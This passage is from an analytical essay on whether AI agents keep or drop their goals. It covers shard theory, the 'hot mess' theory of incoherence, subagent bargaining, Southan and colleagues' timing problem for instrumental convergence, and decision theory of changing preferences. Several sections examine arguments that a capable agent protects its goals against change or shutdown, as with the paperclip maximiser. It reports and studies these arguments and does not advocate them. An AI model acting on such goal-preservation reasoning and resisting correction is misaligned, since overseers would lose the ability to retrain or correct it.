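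Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed a similar idea into shard theory. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, an AI safety research centre at Berkeley, describes a value as an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. Pope and Turner call each such influence a shard. For example, someone sees a friend smile and finds it rewarding. Her brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit or to tell a joke, and similar thoughts come more readily the next time she could see the friend. The summary also retells Pope and Turner's example of a baby who likes juice and learns to grab the pouch, then to look for it, and then to work out where it might be. Developers often train AI by reinforcement too, so its values might form in the same way.

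The medical student might have one shard that responds to patients in pain and another that responds to music. The first has more influence on the ward, and the second has more influence in the concert hall. Her career could then depend on where she spends the summer, even if she never compares medicine and music.

The theory also suggests why people cope so well when their beliefs about the world collapse. Herd and colleagues describe a Christian who helps the poor in order to reach heaven, loses his faith and goes on helping. By then he has come to value helping for its own sake, without deciding to, and he finds a new justification for it. Herd and colleagues see a danger in this flexibility, since people also come to value stamp collecting while their neighbours go hungry.

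Shard theory is hard to test because any new behaviour can be explained by adding a shard, just as the student's uncle could explain any behaviour by tailoring a goal to fit it. The theory makes predictions only when its proponents specify beforehand which situations activate which shards. Having many shards also doesn't mean that they change. The student could keep the same two all her life and still behave differently in different surroundings.

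### Whether cleverer agents are less coherent

Sohl-Dickstein goes further and conjectures that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He calls this the "hot mess" theory of intelligence. One of his reasons is that serving only one goal is a very strong constraint on a system, and should become harder to satisfy as the system grows more complex.

To test the conjecture, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 entities in all, made up of machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people, including one of the list-makers, then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. He asked the intelligence raters to consider each entity's capability and ignore how well the entity used it. The coherence question had several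 phrasings, including how well one could explain the entity's behaviour as "trying to optimize a single fixed utility function" and how far the entity was from being a self-undermining mess. He did not tell the raters his hypothesis, and nobody ranked both qualities.

He averaged the rankings and found that the entities judged more intelligent were also judged less coherent, among living creatures, organisations and models alike. Models were judged much less coherent than living creatures of the same estimated intelligence. He suggests that evolution may explain the gap, because extra intelligence persists in a species only if the animals use it to survive and reproduce. This somewhat supports the idea that selection makes agents more coherent, even if it doesn't give them a single goal.

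Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot, and its eleven raters, who had similar backgrounds and all knew him, are far too few to establish a law about intelligence. They mostly agreed about which entities were intelligent but disagreed widely about which were coherent. The trend was larger than this disagreement would explain by chance, but the raters may not all have been judging the same thing. For example, an animal with five drives that never conflict does not undermine itself, but how well it fits a single fixed utility function might depend on how the rater describes it.

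Using more raters would not remove another possible source of bias. People understand most of the few things a sea anemone does, but a crow does many things they don't understand, so it may look less coherent even if it is just as coherent. Sohl-Dickstein raises this possibility. A chess grandmaster's moves would look erratic to a beginner for the same reason, and the problem would grow with the gap between the agent's intelligence and the observer's. The AI company Anthropic describes the survey's results as subjective judgements, and its researchers have since tried to measure coherence in language models directly.

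Even if the trend is real, a less coherent agent may get more done. Sohl-Dickstein suggests multiplying an agent's total ability by the fraction of it that the agent applies coherently. An agent with an ability of 10 that applies 80 per cent of it scores 8, and one with an ability of 100 that applies 30 per cent scores 30. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* therefore argues for asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings instead of how coherent it is.

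Sohl-Dickstein allows that the trend might reverse. A sufficiently intelligent agent might examine its own behaviour and use its intelligence to become more coherent, as people perhaps do when they found an organisation with a mission.

### How scattered goals might settle

Defenders of stable goals expect this reversal. A robot gardener that wanted a plot full of beans every morning and a lawn every afternoon would dig up the grass each morning and the beans each afternoon, and by autumn it would have neither. It would satisfy both goals better if it could make itself want half a plot of each. Judged by its morning goal, getting rid of the afternoon goal would be better still. The robot therefore has a reason at any hour to give itself fixed goals, but which goals it would choose depends on the hour.

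The argument applies even if the robot starts without a stable goal, so it answers nostalgebraist's question about where one might come from. The second part of the argument is that a gardener with settled goals will accomplish something. If stable agents generally achieve more, they will end up with most of the influence, even if most agents start out unstable.

One can make the same case about parts of an agent that exist side by side. *Why Subagents?* argued that a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function, can be impossible to exploit even though the committee as a whole has none. Suppose the student's medical and musical sides can each veto any change of career. If she is a doctor, the medical side keeps her one, and if she is a cellist, the musical side does the same. She has no overall preference between the two lives, and which one she ends up with depends on where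 she began. The later *Why Not Subagents?* takes up the counterargument that the subagents would make contracts with one another until the whole did maximise a utility function. The student's two sides might each give up the veto in some circumstances in return for something they wanted more.

*Value systematization* describes how an agent can become coherent without bargaining, by coming to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. The student might notice that she likes comforting patients, cheering up friends and playing in hospices, and conclude that she values all three because they make people less lonely. This would make her goals more unified, but it would also change them, and the broader value might require her to give up something she used to love, such as practising alone.

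### What the parts must be able to do

The robot gardener needs a way to bind its later self, and rewriting its own code may provide one. Otherwise its morning decision lasts only until the afternoon, when it wants a lawn again and can still make one. People are mostly in this position, since they can make promises and avoid temptation but can't delete a desire. This may be why human goals have not become stable. If so, human history is poor evidence about machines that can edit themselves. But it is equally possible that most machines will be unable to edit themselves safely, or that their owners won't let them.

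To negotiate, the parts also have to understand what they would gain. A shard that makes a baby reach for juice is a learned response, so it can't negotiate about next year. More sophisticated shards might negotiate on behalf of the rest, or at their expense.

Even parts that can plan and bargain need not settle on fixed priorities. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, consider Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot always halves the cake, each of them gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects

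$$0.9 \times 30 + 0.1 \times 0 = 27$$

Both prefer the second arrangement, but a robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't carry it out. With equal weights, halving the cake scores 20 and giving it all to one person scores 15, so the robot halves it whatever the colour. To follow the arrangement they prefer, the robot must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person assigned to the colour it saw. If the cake is red, Alice's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.45 and the other person's falls from 0.5 to 0.05, so Alice gets the whole cake.

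Critch and Russell prove that, in general, a merged agent acting for people with different beliefs should shift its priorities towards whoever has better predicted its observations. An observer might mistake this for a change of goal, but the agent is following a single policy that everyone accepted at the start. The shift may be smaller within a single mind than between two countries that sign a treaty, because the parts of a mind see the same evidence.

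The parts may also have nothing to gain from merging. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent each part *i* by the probabilities *Pᵢ* it gives to the possible outcomes, with higher probabilities for outcomes it favours. A merged agent has the probabilities

$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

where the weights *βᵢ* add up to 1 and *Z* makes the probabilities do so too. A part gains from the merger if the outcomes it favours become more likely on average than they were under its own probabilities, as measured by the logarithm of those probabilities.

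With only two outcomes, the parts can't all gain from merging. If one part would choose tea 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent, the merged agent chooses it at some rate in between, so the first part gets less tea than it would alone. With three or more outcomes, all the parts can sometimes gain. Suppose the student's medical side would choose playing music in hospices just under 60 per cent of the time, surgery 40 per cent, and an orchestra 0.01 per cent. Her musical side has the same figure for hospices, but the figures for surgery and the orchestra are swapped. With equal weights, the merged student chooses hospices about 98 per cent of the time, and each side's score rises from −0.67 to −0.60. But Lee and colleagues prove that for some groups of parts, no choice of weights benefits every part.

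Their test compares the result of merging with what a part would achieve if it had complete control. Neither of the robot gardener's two goals ever had complete control, so a compromise that fails the test could still serve each goal better than no agreement. The strength of the reason to merge therefore depends on how badly the parts do without an agreement, and a person whose drives rarely interfere with one another has little reason to unify them.

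An agent that decided to unify its goals would face the same difficulty as the designers of any AI system. It would have to write down what it wanted, and any omission or slight error would lead to extreme results when a capable optimiser pursued that goal. The agent might reject any utility function whose results it could foresee conflicting with its present drives. A cautious agent might keep its mixed goals for a long time before it trusted itself to replace them.

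## Whether giving up a goal is irrational

Omohundro and Bostrom expect a capable agent to keep its final goals because an agent that loses a goal is less likely to achieve it. It seems to follow that an agent that knowingly gives up a goal for nothing in return makes a mistake. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They agree that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, but argue that an agent that drops it anyway breaks no rule of instrumental rationality.

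### Looking for the moment of the mistake

In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers her some. On Monday night she decides to drop this goal. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. If she makes a mistake, we should be able to say when. On Monday night nobody is offering her cake, so she doesn't miss any. On Tuesday she turns some down, but by then she no longer has the goal, and nobody has to take the means to a goal they don't have. The timing problem is that there is no time at which Ronya both has the goal and fails to do what it requires.

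The argument concerns only means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends. An agent that also had ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons, could find a reason to give up a goal. Southan and colleagues leave ends-rationality out because people who predict that agents will preserve their goals usually accept the orthogonality thesis, and so can't assume that a very intelligent machine would choose its ends well.

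They set aside two other ways in which changing a goal could be a mistake. Someone who stops caring whether her values are consistent may become less happy, in which case she has misjudged her own interests. Someone who thinks murder is wrong has a reason not to turn herself into someone who would commit it. But the prediction is supposed to cover machines that have no well-being and no moral beliefs, so its defenders can't rely on either kind of mistake.

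Southan and colleagues claim only that an agent can be instrumentally rational without keeping its goals. They don't predict that machines will drop their goals, and Ronya would also have been rational to keep hers.

### Marian and the button

Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints until evening and doesn't press it. The next morning she doesn't care about the wall, and it stays half white.

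According to Southan and colleagues, Marian is never instrumentally irrational. On the first day she has the goal and works towards it. On the second day she does nothing for the wall, but she no longer has the goal.

Most readers will object that she goes wrong on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall then, and she knows she won't get one unless she presses it. Declining to take a necessary means to a goal one still has is about as clear as instrumental irrationality gets.

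Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They accept that an agent normally violates means-rationality if it ensures now that it will later lack the means it needs. Marian would be irrational, for example, if she poured tomorrow's paint down the drain. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. Without paint, Marian would still want the wall to be blue on the second day but be unable to paint it. If she abandoned the goal, she would never be in that position, because she would no longer have the goal when she failed to achieve it.

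This last point is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because whether someone is means-irrational doesn't depend on whether they achieve their goal. Suppose Marian pours away the paint and a neighbour leaves two full tins at her gate the next morning. She finishes the wall, but pouring away the paint was still foolish. Or suppose she does everything right and a lorry demolishes the wall. She fails, but she has made no mistake. Pouring away the paint was irrational because of the combination of what she wanted, believed and did that evening, and the same combination is present when she ignores the button.

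Philosophers use "means" broadly, so keeping a goal can count as one even if it isn't a means in the ordinary sense, as paint is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) counts anything that prevents a possible obstacle, such as a vaccination that stops a disease from interrupting the school year. Marian's button similarly keeps her own indifference from getting in the way of painting the wall.

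The exception is also hard to limit to goals. Suppose Marian could take a pill that evening that would kill her painlessly in the night. Dead people have no goals, so she would again never have the goal and fail to achieve it. If that means ignoring the button isn't irrational, then taking the pill doesn't seem irrational either, and staying alive would not be instrumentally required. The standard argument for self-preservation, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* repeats from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Someone could accept that this argument fails too, but an account on which Marian can rationally take the pill while wanting above all to finish the wall leaves out much of what people mean by instrumental rationality.

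### Wide and narrow scope

Ronya is harder to criticise than Marian because Ronya changed her mind, whereas Marian kept her goal all day and let it lapse. To see why this difference matters, we need to state more exactly the rule that both might have broken.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is considerable agreement that a person violates some requirement if, at the same time, she intends to achieve an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and doesn't intend that means. The word "now" matters because an intention can sometimes wait. A new doctoral student knows she will have to submit final paperwork in five years, but she needn't intend to do so today, because she can trust herself to deal with it when the time comes. Marian can't leave it until later, because tomorrow will be too late to press the button, and she knows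 she won't want to.

Philosophers disagree about what the requirement is. Let *I(E)* mean that she intends the end, *I(M)* that she intends the means, and *B* that she believes she will achieve the end only if she intends the means. *O* stands for "rationality requires that". The two main readings are

$$\text{Narrow scope:} \quad \big(I(E) \wedge B\big) \rightarrow O\big[I(M)\big]$$

$$\text{Wide scope:} \quad O\big[\big(I(E) \wedge B\big) \rightarrow I(M)\big]$$

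On the narrow reading, a person who has an end and believes that some means is necessary to it must intend that means. On the wide reading, she must avoid having the end and the belief without intending the means, which she can do by intending the means, giving up the end or changing the belief.

Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If "rationality requires" implies "he ought", then on the narrow reading he ought to intend the murder merely because he intends to stay in power. The wide reading is attractive in cases like this because it allows him to give up the goal of staying in power instead.

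Marian has at least three options on the first day:

| What Marian does | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps the goal and presses the button | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Keeps the goal until night and doesn't press | Violated | Violated |
| Gives up the goal that evening and doesn't press | No longer applies | Satisfied |

In the original story she takes the second option, which is irrational on both readings. Ronya's case resembles the third. Once she has dropped her goal, she is not neglecting the means to any end she has. Neither reading requires an agent to keep its ends. Bratman and colleagues argued that limited agents have reason to stick to their plans, but only to save thinking time, and the agents could still revise those plans.

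Southan and colleagues are therefore right about an agent that simply changes its mind. If the medical student intends to become a doctor on Tuesday but drops that intention by Wednesday, she breaks no rule about means and ends, and any mistake she made was about which life is worth having.

A defender of Marian could try to move her into the third row. She knows that she won't finish the wall if she doesn't press the button. Many philosophers think that intention involves some kind of belief, so perhaps nobody can fully intend to do what she is certain she won't do. In that case, deciding not to press would amount to giving up the goal immediately, and Marian would be coherent after all. But she would then have no reason to go on painting that afternoon. This defence is plausible if she puts down her brush when she makes the decision, but not if she carries on for another three hours. The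 philosopher Jonathan Way suggests that intending an end without the means wastes effort, and three hours of painting a wall she is going to leave unfinished would be a good example.

It wouldn't help Marian either to say that intentions don't matter until one acts on them. In *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, Brunero discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's theory, in which the requirements of instrumental rationality apply because of intentional action rather than intention. Marian has been painting since breakfast, so the requirements would already apply to her on this theory.

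The third row is also less useful to a machine than it might seem. People often drop a goal without choosing to, or drop one for the sake of another. The student could give up medicine because she also loved music. But a paperclip maximiser still has its goal when it decides whether to delete it, so it would have to delete the goal for the sake of paperclips. The wide reading permits it to have no such goal without giving it a motive to delete the one it has.

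None of this shows that Marian *ought* to press the button. The encyclopedia distinguishes being coherent from doing what one has reason to do. A madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war is coherent if he presses the launch button, but he ought not to press it if reasons depend on what is really valuable. If he also had a button like Marian's, he would have to press it to be coherent, though everyone else would have reason to hope that he forgot.

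### Which goal judges the future

The disagreement about Marian depends partly on how an agent with a goal values what happens after the goal is gone. Let $s_t$ be the state of the world at time *t*, and let $V_t$ be the value of a state according to the goal that the agent has at that time. Its goal now is $V_0$. An agent could choose the actions that maximise either of these:

$$\text{Judging by the present goal:} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} V_0(s_t)\Big]$$

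$$\text{Judging by the goal of the time:} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} V_t(s_t)\Big]$$

The two sums differ only when the goal can change, as they did for Everitt and colleagues' realistic and hedonistic chess agents. Most of what an agent does therefore won't show which sum it maximises.

We can show quite simply that the first kind of agent has a reason to protect its goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* represents an agent's situation by a decision tree *T*, which branches wherever the agent makes a choice or chance intervenes. Each plan for getting through the tree gives the possible outcomes certain probabilities, and such a set of probabilities is called a lottery. Let *L(T)* be all the lotteries the agent could obtain by following one plan or another. An agent with utility function *u* values the tree at the expected utility of the best one:

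$$u(T) = \max_{l \in L(T)} u(l)$$

This formula takes for granted that the agent will still be maximising *u* when it makes its later choices. The model therefore doesn't prove that agents keep their goals, because it assumes that they do. But we can use it to ask what the agent would think of a change. Suppose that it will be maximising some other function, *v*, by the time it gets to the tree. It will then choose the lottery that is best according to *v*, which we can call $l_v$. Since $l_v$ is one of the lotteries in *L(T)*, it can't be better by the original standard than the best of them:

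$$u(l_v) \le u(T)$$

So keeping the goal is never worse by the agent's present standard, and it is better unless the new goal would lead to equally good actions by that standard. A paperclip maximiser that became a paperclip minimiser would do far worse by its original standard. The comparison assumes that the agent faces the same decision tree with either goal, which excludes the bargains and threats that Miller and colleagues describe.

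An agent of the second kind may or may not protect its goal. Suppose only the evening of the second day counts, and Marian scores 1 if the goal she has then is satisfied. If she presses the button, there is a 0.9 chance that the rain will hold off and she will finish the wall, so pressing is worth 0.9 on both ways of judging. The value of not pressing depends on what she will want instead.

| If she doesn't press, Marian will want | Chance of getting it | Value by her present goal | Value by the goal of the time |
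| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To sit in the garden | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| To learn a hard piano piece by evening | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Nothing in particular | None to get | 0 | 0 |

If she judges by her present goal, she presses in all three cases. If she judges each outcome by the goal she has at the time, she presses in the last two, but in the first she gives up the blue wall because sitting in the garden is easier. Judging this way, if she could pick her next goal, she would pick one she couldn't fail to achieve. She would also need a common scale on which a satisfied wish for a blue wall and a satisfied wish for a sunny chair both score 1, and it isn't obvious where she would get that scale. An agent that judges everything by its present goal doesn't need to compare the two wishes.

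Southan and colleagues claim only that once Marian's old goal has gone, failing to achieve it doesn't count against her. They don't say that she should judge by whatever goal she has at the time, or that she must gain anything from her new one. In Ronya's case, the goal of eating cake goes unmet on Tuesday, but it is no longer *her* goal. This works as a test of whether an agent has neglected a goal it has. It would be a very odd thing to aim at, since an agent that tried to minimise its own failures in this sense would do best to want nothing.

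Either of the two sums can describe what it is to have a goal, because people have goals of both sorts. On Monday, Ronya probably wants cake on Tuesday only if she still feels like it then, so she loses nothing if she stops feeling like it. An amateur naturalist who wants a rare beetle to survive has a goal that is about the beetle, so he wants it to survive even if he stops caring about beetles. If he were offered a drug that would replace this wish with one that is easier to satisfy, he would have a reason to refuse, even if he would be just as happy afterwards and thinks there is nothing wrong with letting beetles die out. People feel that Marian has made a mistake because they assume that her goal is like his, as the goals in stories about paperclip maximisers always are. If she wanted the wall blue only if she would still like it blue, she could ignore the button without making a mistake.

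The conclusion that dropping a goal is irrational follows only if the goal is unconditional and the agent still has it when deciding whether to drop it. A machine's goals might not meet these conditions. A thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps the room at that temperature, but it does nothing to stop anyone from turning it down to 15. Some people would say that it has no goal, while others would say that it has one but no tendency to protect it. A far more capable system could be designed to treat its goals in the same way.

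### From rationality to prediction

Whether an agent will change its goal is a separate question from whether changing it would be irrational. Dennis sets out the usual argument that a machine will keep its utility function, in which the machine judges the future by its present goal and foresees what its actions will do to that goal. The argument doesn't include any claim about irrationality, so it implies that the machine would protect its goal even if giving it up were not irrational.

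Similarly, an agent may do something irrational. People who want above all to be healthy still smoke, and somebody in Marian's position might well forget about the button or put it off until midnight. Tětek and colleagues' imperfect agents could lose their goals through a series of small errors. Being irrational makes a choice less likely only to the extent that the agent is rational.

Predicting that agents will preserve their goals doesn't require a rule against changing them, either. Bostrom claimed that many intelligent agents are *likely* to pursue goals that would help them in a wide range of situations. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to examine what instrumentally rational agents would do if their basic desires were selected at random. Gallow finds a bias towards choices that preserve those desires, as Bostrom conjectured, and another towards choices that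 leave less to chance. Such a bias can exist even if the agents that choose otherwise are making no mistake. Even if Southan and colleagues were right about Marian, it would still be sensible to predict that an agent that chooses whatever best serves its present goal will press the button.

It is less clear how many machines will be agents of that kind. Engineers may well build them, since a system working on a month-long project has to choose today's actions based on what it will have achieved by the end of the month. But this is a guess about what engineers will find useful, and relying on it makes the argument narrower than the original, which was meant to apply to any sufficiently intelligent agent, even one quite unlike people or existing machines.

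An agent that judges actions by its present goal may still give up that goal if it doesn't look far enough ahead. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips can take either of two actions. Both make ten paperclips immediately, but one also changes its goal to baking cakes. If the machine considers only the next step, the actions are equally good and it might take either. If it considers two steps, it will predict that changing its goal would stop it making paperclips, and it will refuse the change. Its goal is the same in both cases, so accepting the change would be a result of limited foresight rather than a weaker commitment to paperclips.

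## How decision theory treats preferences that change

Southan and colleagues argued that an agent can drop a goal without breaking any rule about means and ends. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, has no rule against dropping a goal either. In this theory, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, and its preferences must be consistent at the time it chooses. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) sets out the usual consistency requirements. A student who prefers medicine to law can't also prefer law to medicine. If she prefers medicine to law and law to banking, she must prefer medicine to banking. For any two careers, she must either prefer one or be indifferent between them, though many philosophers find this last requirement too demanding.

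These consistency requirements all apply to preferences at a single moment. A student who prefers medicine to music on Monday and music to medicine on Tuesday can satisfy them all on both days. Decision theorists have usually assumed that preferences stay the same, but consistency does not require them to.

Many apparent changes of preference need no special treatment, because only the agent's information has changed. Suppose the student values arriving on time at 10 and arriving late at 0. She thinks the train has a 0.9 chance of getting her there on time and the bus a 0.6 chance, so the train is worth 9 to her and the bus 6. Then she hears about a strike and lowers her estimate for the train to 0.2. The train is now worth 2 and she prefers the bus, although she values punctuality as much as before. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker hoped to explain apparent changes of taste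 without a change in basic preferences.

Learning something can also change basic preferences. The news that a friend has died might make the student stop caring about her career, even though she learns nothing from it about how to succeed in one. To tell which kind of change has occurred, we have to check whether her new preference follows from her old basic preferences and what she has learned.

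### Plans that a later self will not carry out

The difficult cases for the theory are those in which an agent foresees that its basic preferences will change. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer who plans how best to spread a fixed stock of goods over the coming years but is free to reconsider later. The consumer will usually abandon the plan, even if all his forecasts turn out to be right.

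The reason is that he gives less weight to a pleasure the further off it is, so the weights shift as time passes. Strotz proved that he is certain to stick to his plans only if the weight of a pleasure *d* days away has the form

$$\lambda(d) = k^{d}$$

for some constant *k*. With weights of this form, each day that passes brings every future date one day closer and divides its weight by the same number, *k*. The dates keep their relative importance, and so the best plan stays the best. With any other pattern of weights, some dates gain on others as they approach. This is why the woman who planned in the morning to make lasagne wanted a takeaway when she reached the shop.

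A consumer who doesn't notice the problem keeps making plans and breaking them, and Strotz calls him a spendthrift. One who does notice can bind himself in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Strotz chose to receive his own salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest he could have used. If the consumer can't bind himself, he can reject any plan he knows he won't carry out and choose the best of the rest. Strotz calls this consistent planning.

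Strotz thought that people would bind themselves more often if they were surer of their future tastes and opportunities. Because they are unsure, they will also pay to keep their options open.

### The potential addict

The economist Peter Hammond (1976) studied the same problem with a small decision tree. A man first decides whether to try an addictive drug. If he tries it, he then decides whether to stop or carry on. At the start, he would most like to try the drug and stop, but he would sooner never touch it than become an addict. Once he has tried it, he will prefer to carry on. We can add some made-up numbers:

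| Outcome | Value to him at the start | Value to him once he has tried it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tries it and stops | 10 | 3 |
| Never tries it | 6 | No longer possible |
| Tries it and carries on | 0 | 8 |

A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now and assumes that he will follow it. He tries the drug, intending to stop, but becomes an addict, an outcome he valued at 0 when he began. A sophisticated chooser works backwards from the last decision. He sees that he would keep taking the drug if he tried it, so trying it is worth 0 to him and refusing it is worth 6, and he refuses. A resolute chooser, a type that the philosopher Edward McClennen defended, plans to try the drug and then stop, and he does stop because that was the plan. He gets the outcome that he valued at 10.

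In these terms, Everitt and colleagues' ignorant chess agent is naive and their realistic one is sophisticated, because only the realistic agent predicts how its modified self will play.

Suppose a clinic offers to cut off the man's supply after one dose. The sophisticated chooser would pay anything less than 4 for this, since it would let him have the outcome worth 10 instead of the one worth 6. The naive and resolute choosers would pay nothing because both expect to stop without the clinic's help, though only the resolute chooser actually would.

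It is hard to explain why the resolute chooser stops. When the time comes he would rather carry on, and he will if he acts on his preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes a puzzle by Gregory Kavka that raises the same difficulty without any change of taste. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. The money will be in your account before the afternoon, and you keep it whether or not you drink the toxin, so by then you will have no reason to drink it. If you know this tonight, you may be unable to form the intention. A resolute agent could form it, and would gain a million dollars and be ill for a day. Resoluteness can therefore be useful, but the puzzle doesn't show that everyone can choose to be resolute. A limited agent can get some of the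 same benefit from the plans Bratman and colleagues describe, which resist reconsideration.

### Paying to swap and paying to swap back

Joan has a ticket for play B on Wednesday night. On Monday she prefers play A and pays 1 to swap. On Tuesday she prefers B again and pays 1 to swap back. She ends up with the ticket she started with and is 2 poorer. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump, and often take it as proof that the agent's preferences are irrational.

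Joan's loss depends on what she foresees and what she can do about it. Suppose each day her favourite ticket is worth 5 more to her than the other.

| Joan | On Monday | On Tuesday | Ends with | Spends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | Pays 1 for A | Pays 1 for B | B | 2 |
| Sophisticated | Keeps B | Keeps B | B | 0 |
| Sophisticated, and able to make the swap final for 1 more | Pays 2 for A | Wants B but can't swap | A | 2 |
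| Resolute | Pays 1 for A | Wants B but keeps A | A | 1 |

Foresight is enough to protect Joan from the money pump. She sees on Monday that she would only swap back, so she doesn't make the first swap. If she can also bind herself not to swap back, she may spend as much as she would without foresight. But she then gets a ticket that, by her Monday preferences, is worth 5 more than her old one for a price of 2, though she will regret the trade on Tuesday.

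If Joan were hiring musical instruments to play each evening, paying twice would not look foolish, because she would have the cello on Monday, when she wanted it, and the violin on Tuesday. The theatre case looks worse because she gets no use out of the A ticket between the two payments.

Joan's case also differs from that of the trader who paid three pence to swap his banana for two other fruits in turn and then back again. If he simultaneously prefers each fruit to the one before, he can't rank the fruits, and a dealer can charge him for the same swaps as often as they like. Joan can rank her tickets on both days, and nobody can take more money from her in this way until she changes her mind again.

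Preferences that never change can do much more damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who wears an electrical device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he can move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so he always prefers to go up. He would also much rather be at 0 than at 1,000, where he will have $10 million and be in excruciating pain. His preferences are the same every week, and following them leads to an outcome he finds unacceptable.

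Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, denies that exploitability makes changing preferences irrational. If it did, every switch between two options would be irrational, because anyone who switches, for any reason, can be exploited in the way Joan was. Pettigrew adds that Joan has no particular reason to expect those two offers on those two days. A steady preference for B would have saved her money when both offers came, but if only Monday's offer had come, it would have left her with the ticket she then liked less.

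Pettigrew compares this with a similar argument about beliefs. Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that Andi is under five feet tall but only 40 per cent sure that Andi is under six feet. You would pay £9 for a bet that returns £10 if Andi is under five feet, and you would sell for £4 a bet that costs you £10 if Andi is under six feet. These two trades leave you £5 down. If Andi is under five feet, the bets cancel out, and if Andi is over six feet, neither pays out, so you lose £5 in both cases. If Andi is in between, you lose £15.

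Here too, you might never meet anyone who offers you these bets, but Mark Schervish's mathematical results give a better reason to change your beliefs. Some other set of beliefs is certain to serve you better on average across all the bets you might face, however tall Andi is. The proof requires a fixed scale for measuring how well each bet turns out. Joan's scale changes between Monday and Tuesday, so there is no similar proof that steady preferences would serve her better.

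Pettigrew's argument shows that Joan was not irrational to change her mind, but she was still careless if she could easily have predicted on Monday what she would want on Tuesday and didn't.

### Whose preferences should count

The potential addict's table and decision tree, with the same numbers, also fit a very different story. A medical student would most like to spend a year playing the cello and then return to medicine. She would rather never start than give up medicine for good, but she knows that after a year of playing she will want to give it up. If she is sophisticated, she doesn't start. We readily agree that the potential addict should protect himself from becoming an addict, but it is less clear that the student should protect herself from becoming a cellist.

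In Pettigrew's version of Derek Parfit's Russian nobleman example, a young socialist count is going to inherit large estates and wants to give them to the peasants. He signs a document that will transfer the land when his father dies, and arranges that only his wife can cancel it. Fearing that he will lose his ideals, he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to cancel it. Years later he asks, and Parfit thinks she should refuse. Normally a person can release someone from a promise made to him, but Parfit thinks the count can't. Parfit's reason is that the older man is, in an ethically important sense, no longer the person to whom she made the promise.

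Strotz had come close to this idea while discussing whether a government should respect a consumer's choices when the consumer's plans conflict. He wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals" and that comparing their interests is as difficult as comparing those of different people.

In "Big Decisions" (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit discussed choices that change the chooser's core beliefs and desires. The chooser may judge such a choice by one standard before making it and by another afterward. Asking which of the two people they would rather be may not settle which standard to use, because that preference can change too.

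L. A. Paul raised a further problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). A woman deciding whether to have her first child can't know what being a parent will be like for her until she is one, so she has no reliable utility to put into the calculation. Paul suggests that she ask instead whether she wants to discover what that life is like. Pettigrew replies that she can treat the unknown utility like any other uncertainty. If she thinks there is a 0.3 chance that parenthood will be worth 20 to her and a 0.7 chance that it will be worth 5, its expected utility is 9.5. Paul objects that a choice based on other parents' reports would not be authentic. Even if Pettigrew is right, the woman still has to decide whether her present values or her future ones should count.

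Expecting to be glad of a choice is an unreliable reason to make it, as Pettigrew's example of Deborah shows. Deborah has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, but if she waits three months, there is no such risk. If she doesn't wait, she will come to love that particular child and will not wish that she had had another one instead. She will be glad she didn't wait, but this is a poor reason not to wait. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses a similar objection to judging government "nudges" by whether people approve of the choices they were steered into. If the choice changed their values, their approval may show only that their values changed. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser that someone has converted to baking cakes would approve of the conversion.

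### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew proposes to treat a person's past, present and future selves as a group that has to make a joint decision. When the outcome of each option is certain, the utility of option *a* is a weighted average of its utilities to the different selves:

$$U(a) = \alpha_{\text{past}}\,U_{\text{past}}(a) + \alpha_{\text{now}}\,U_{\text{now}}(a) + \alpha_{\text{future}}\,U_{\text{future}}(a)$$

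The weights, written *α*, add up to 1. When outcomes are uncertain, the person uses her present beliefs to work out the average.

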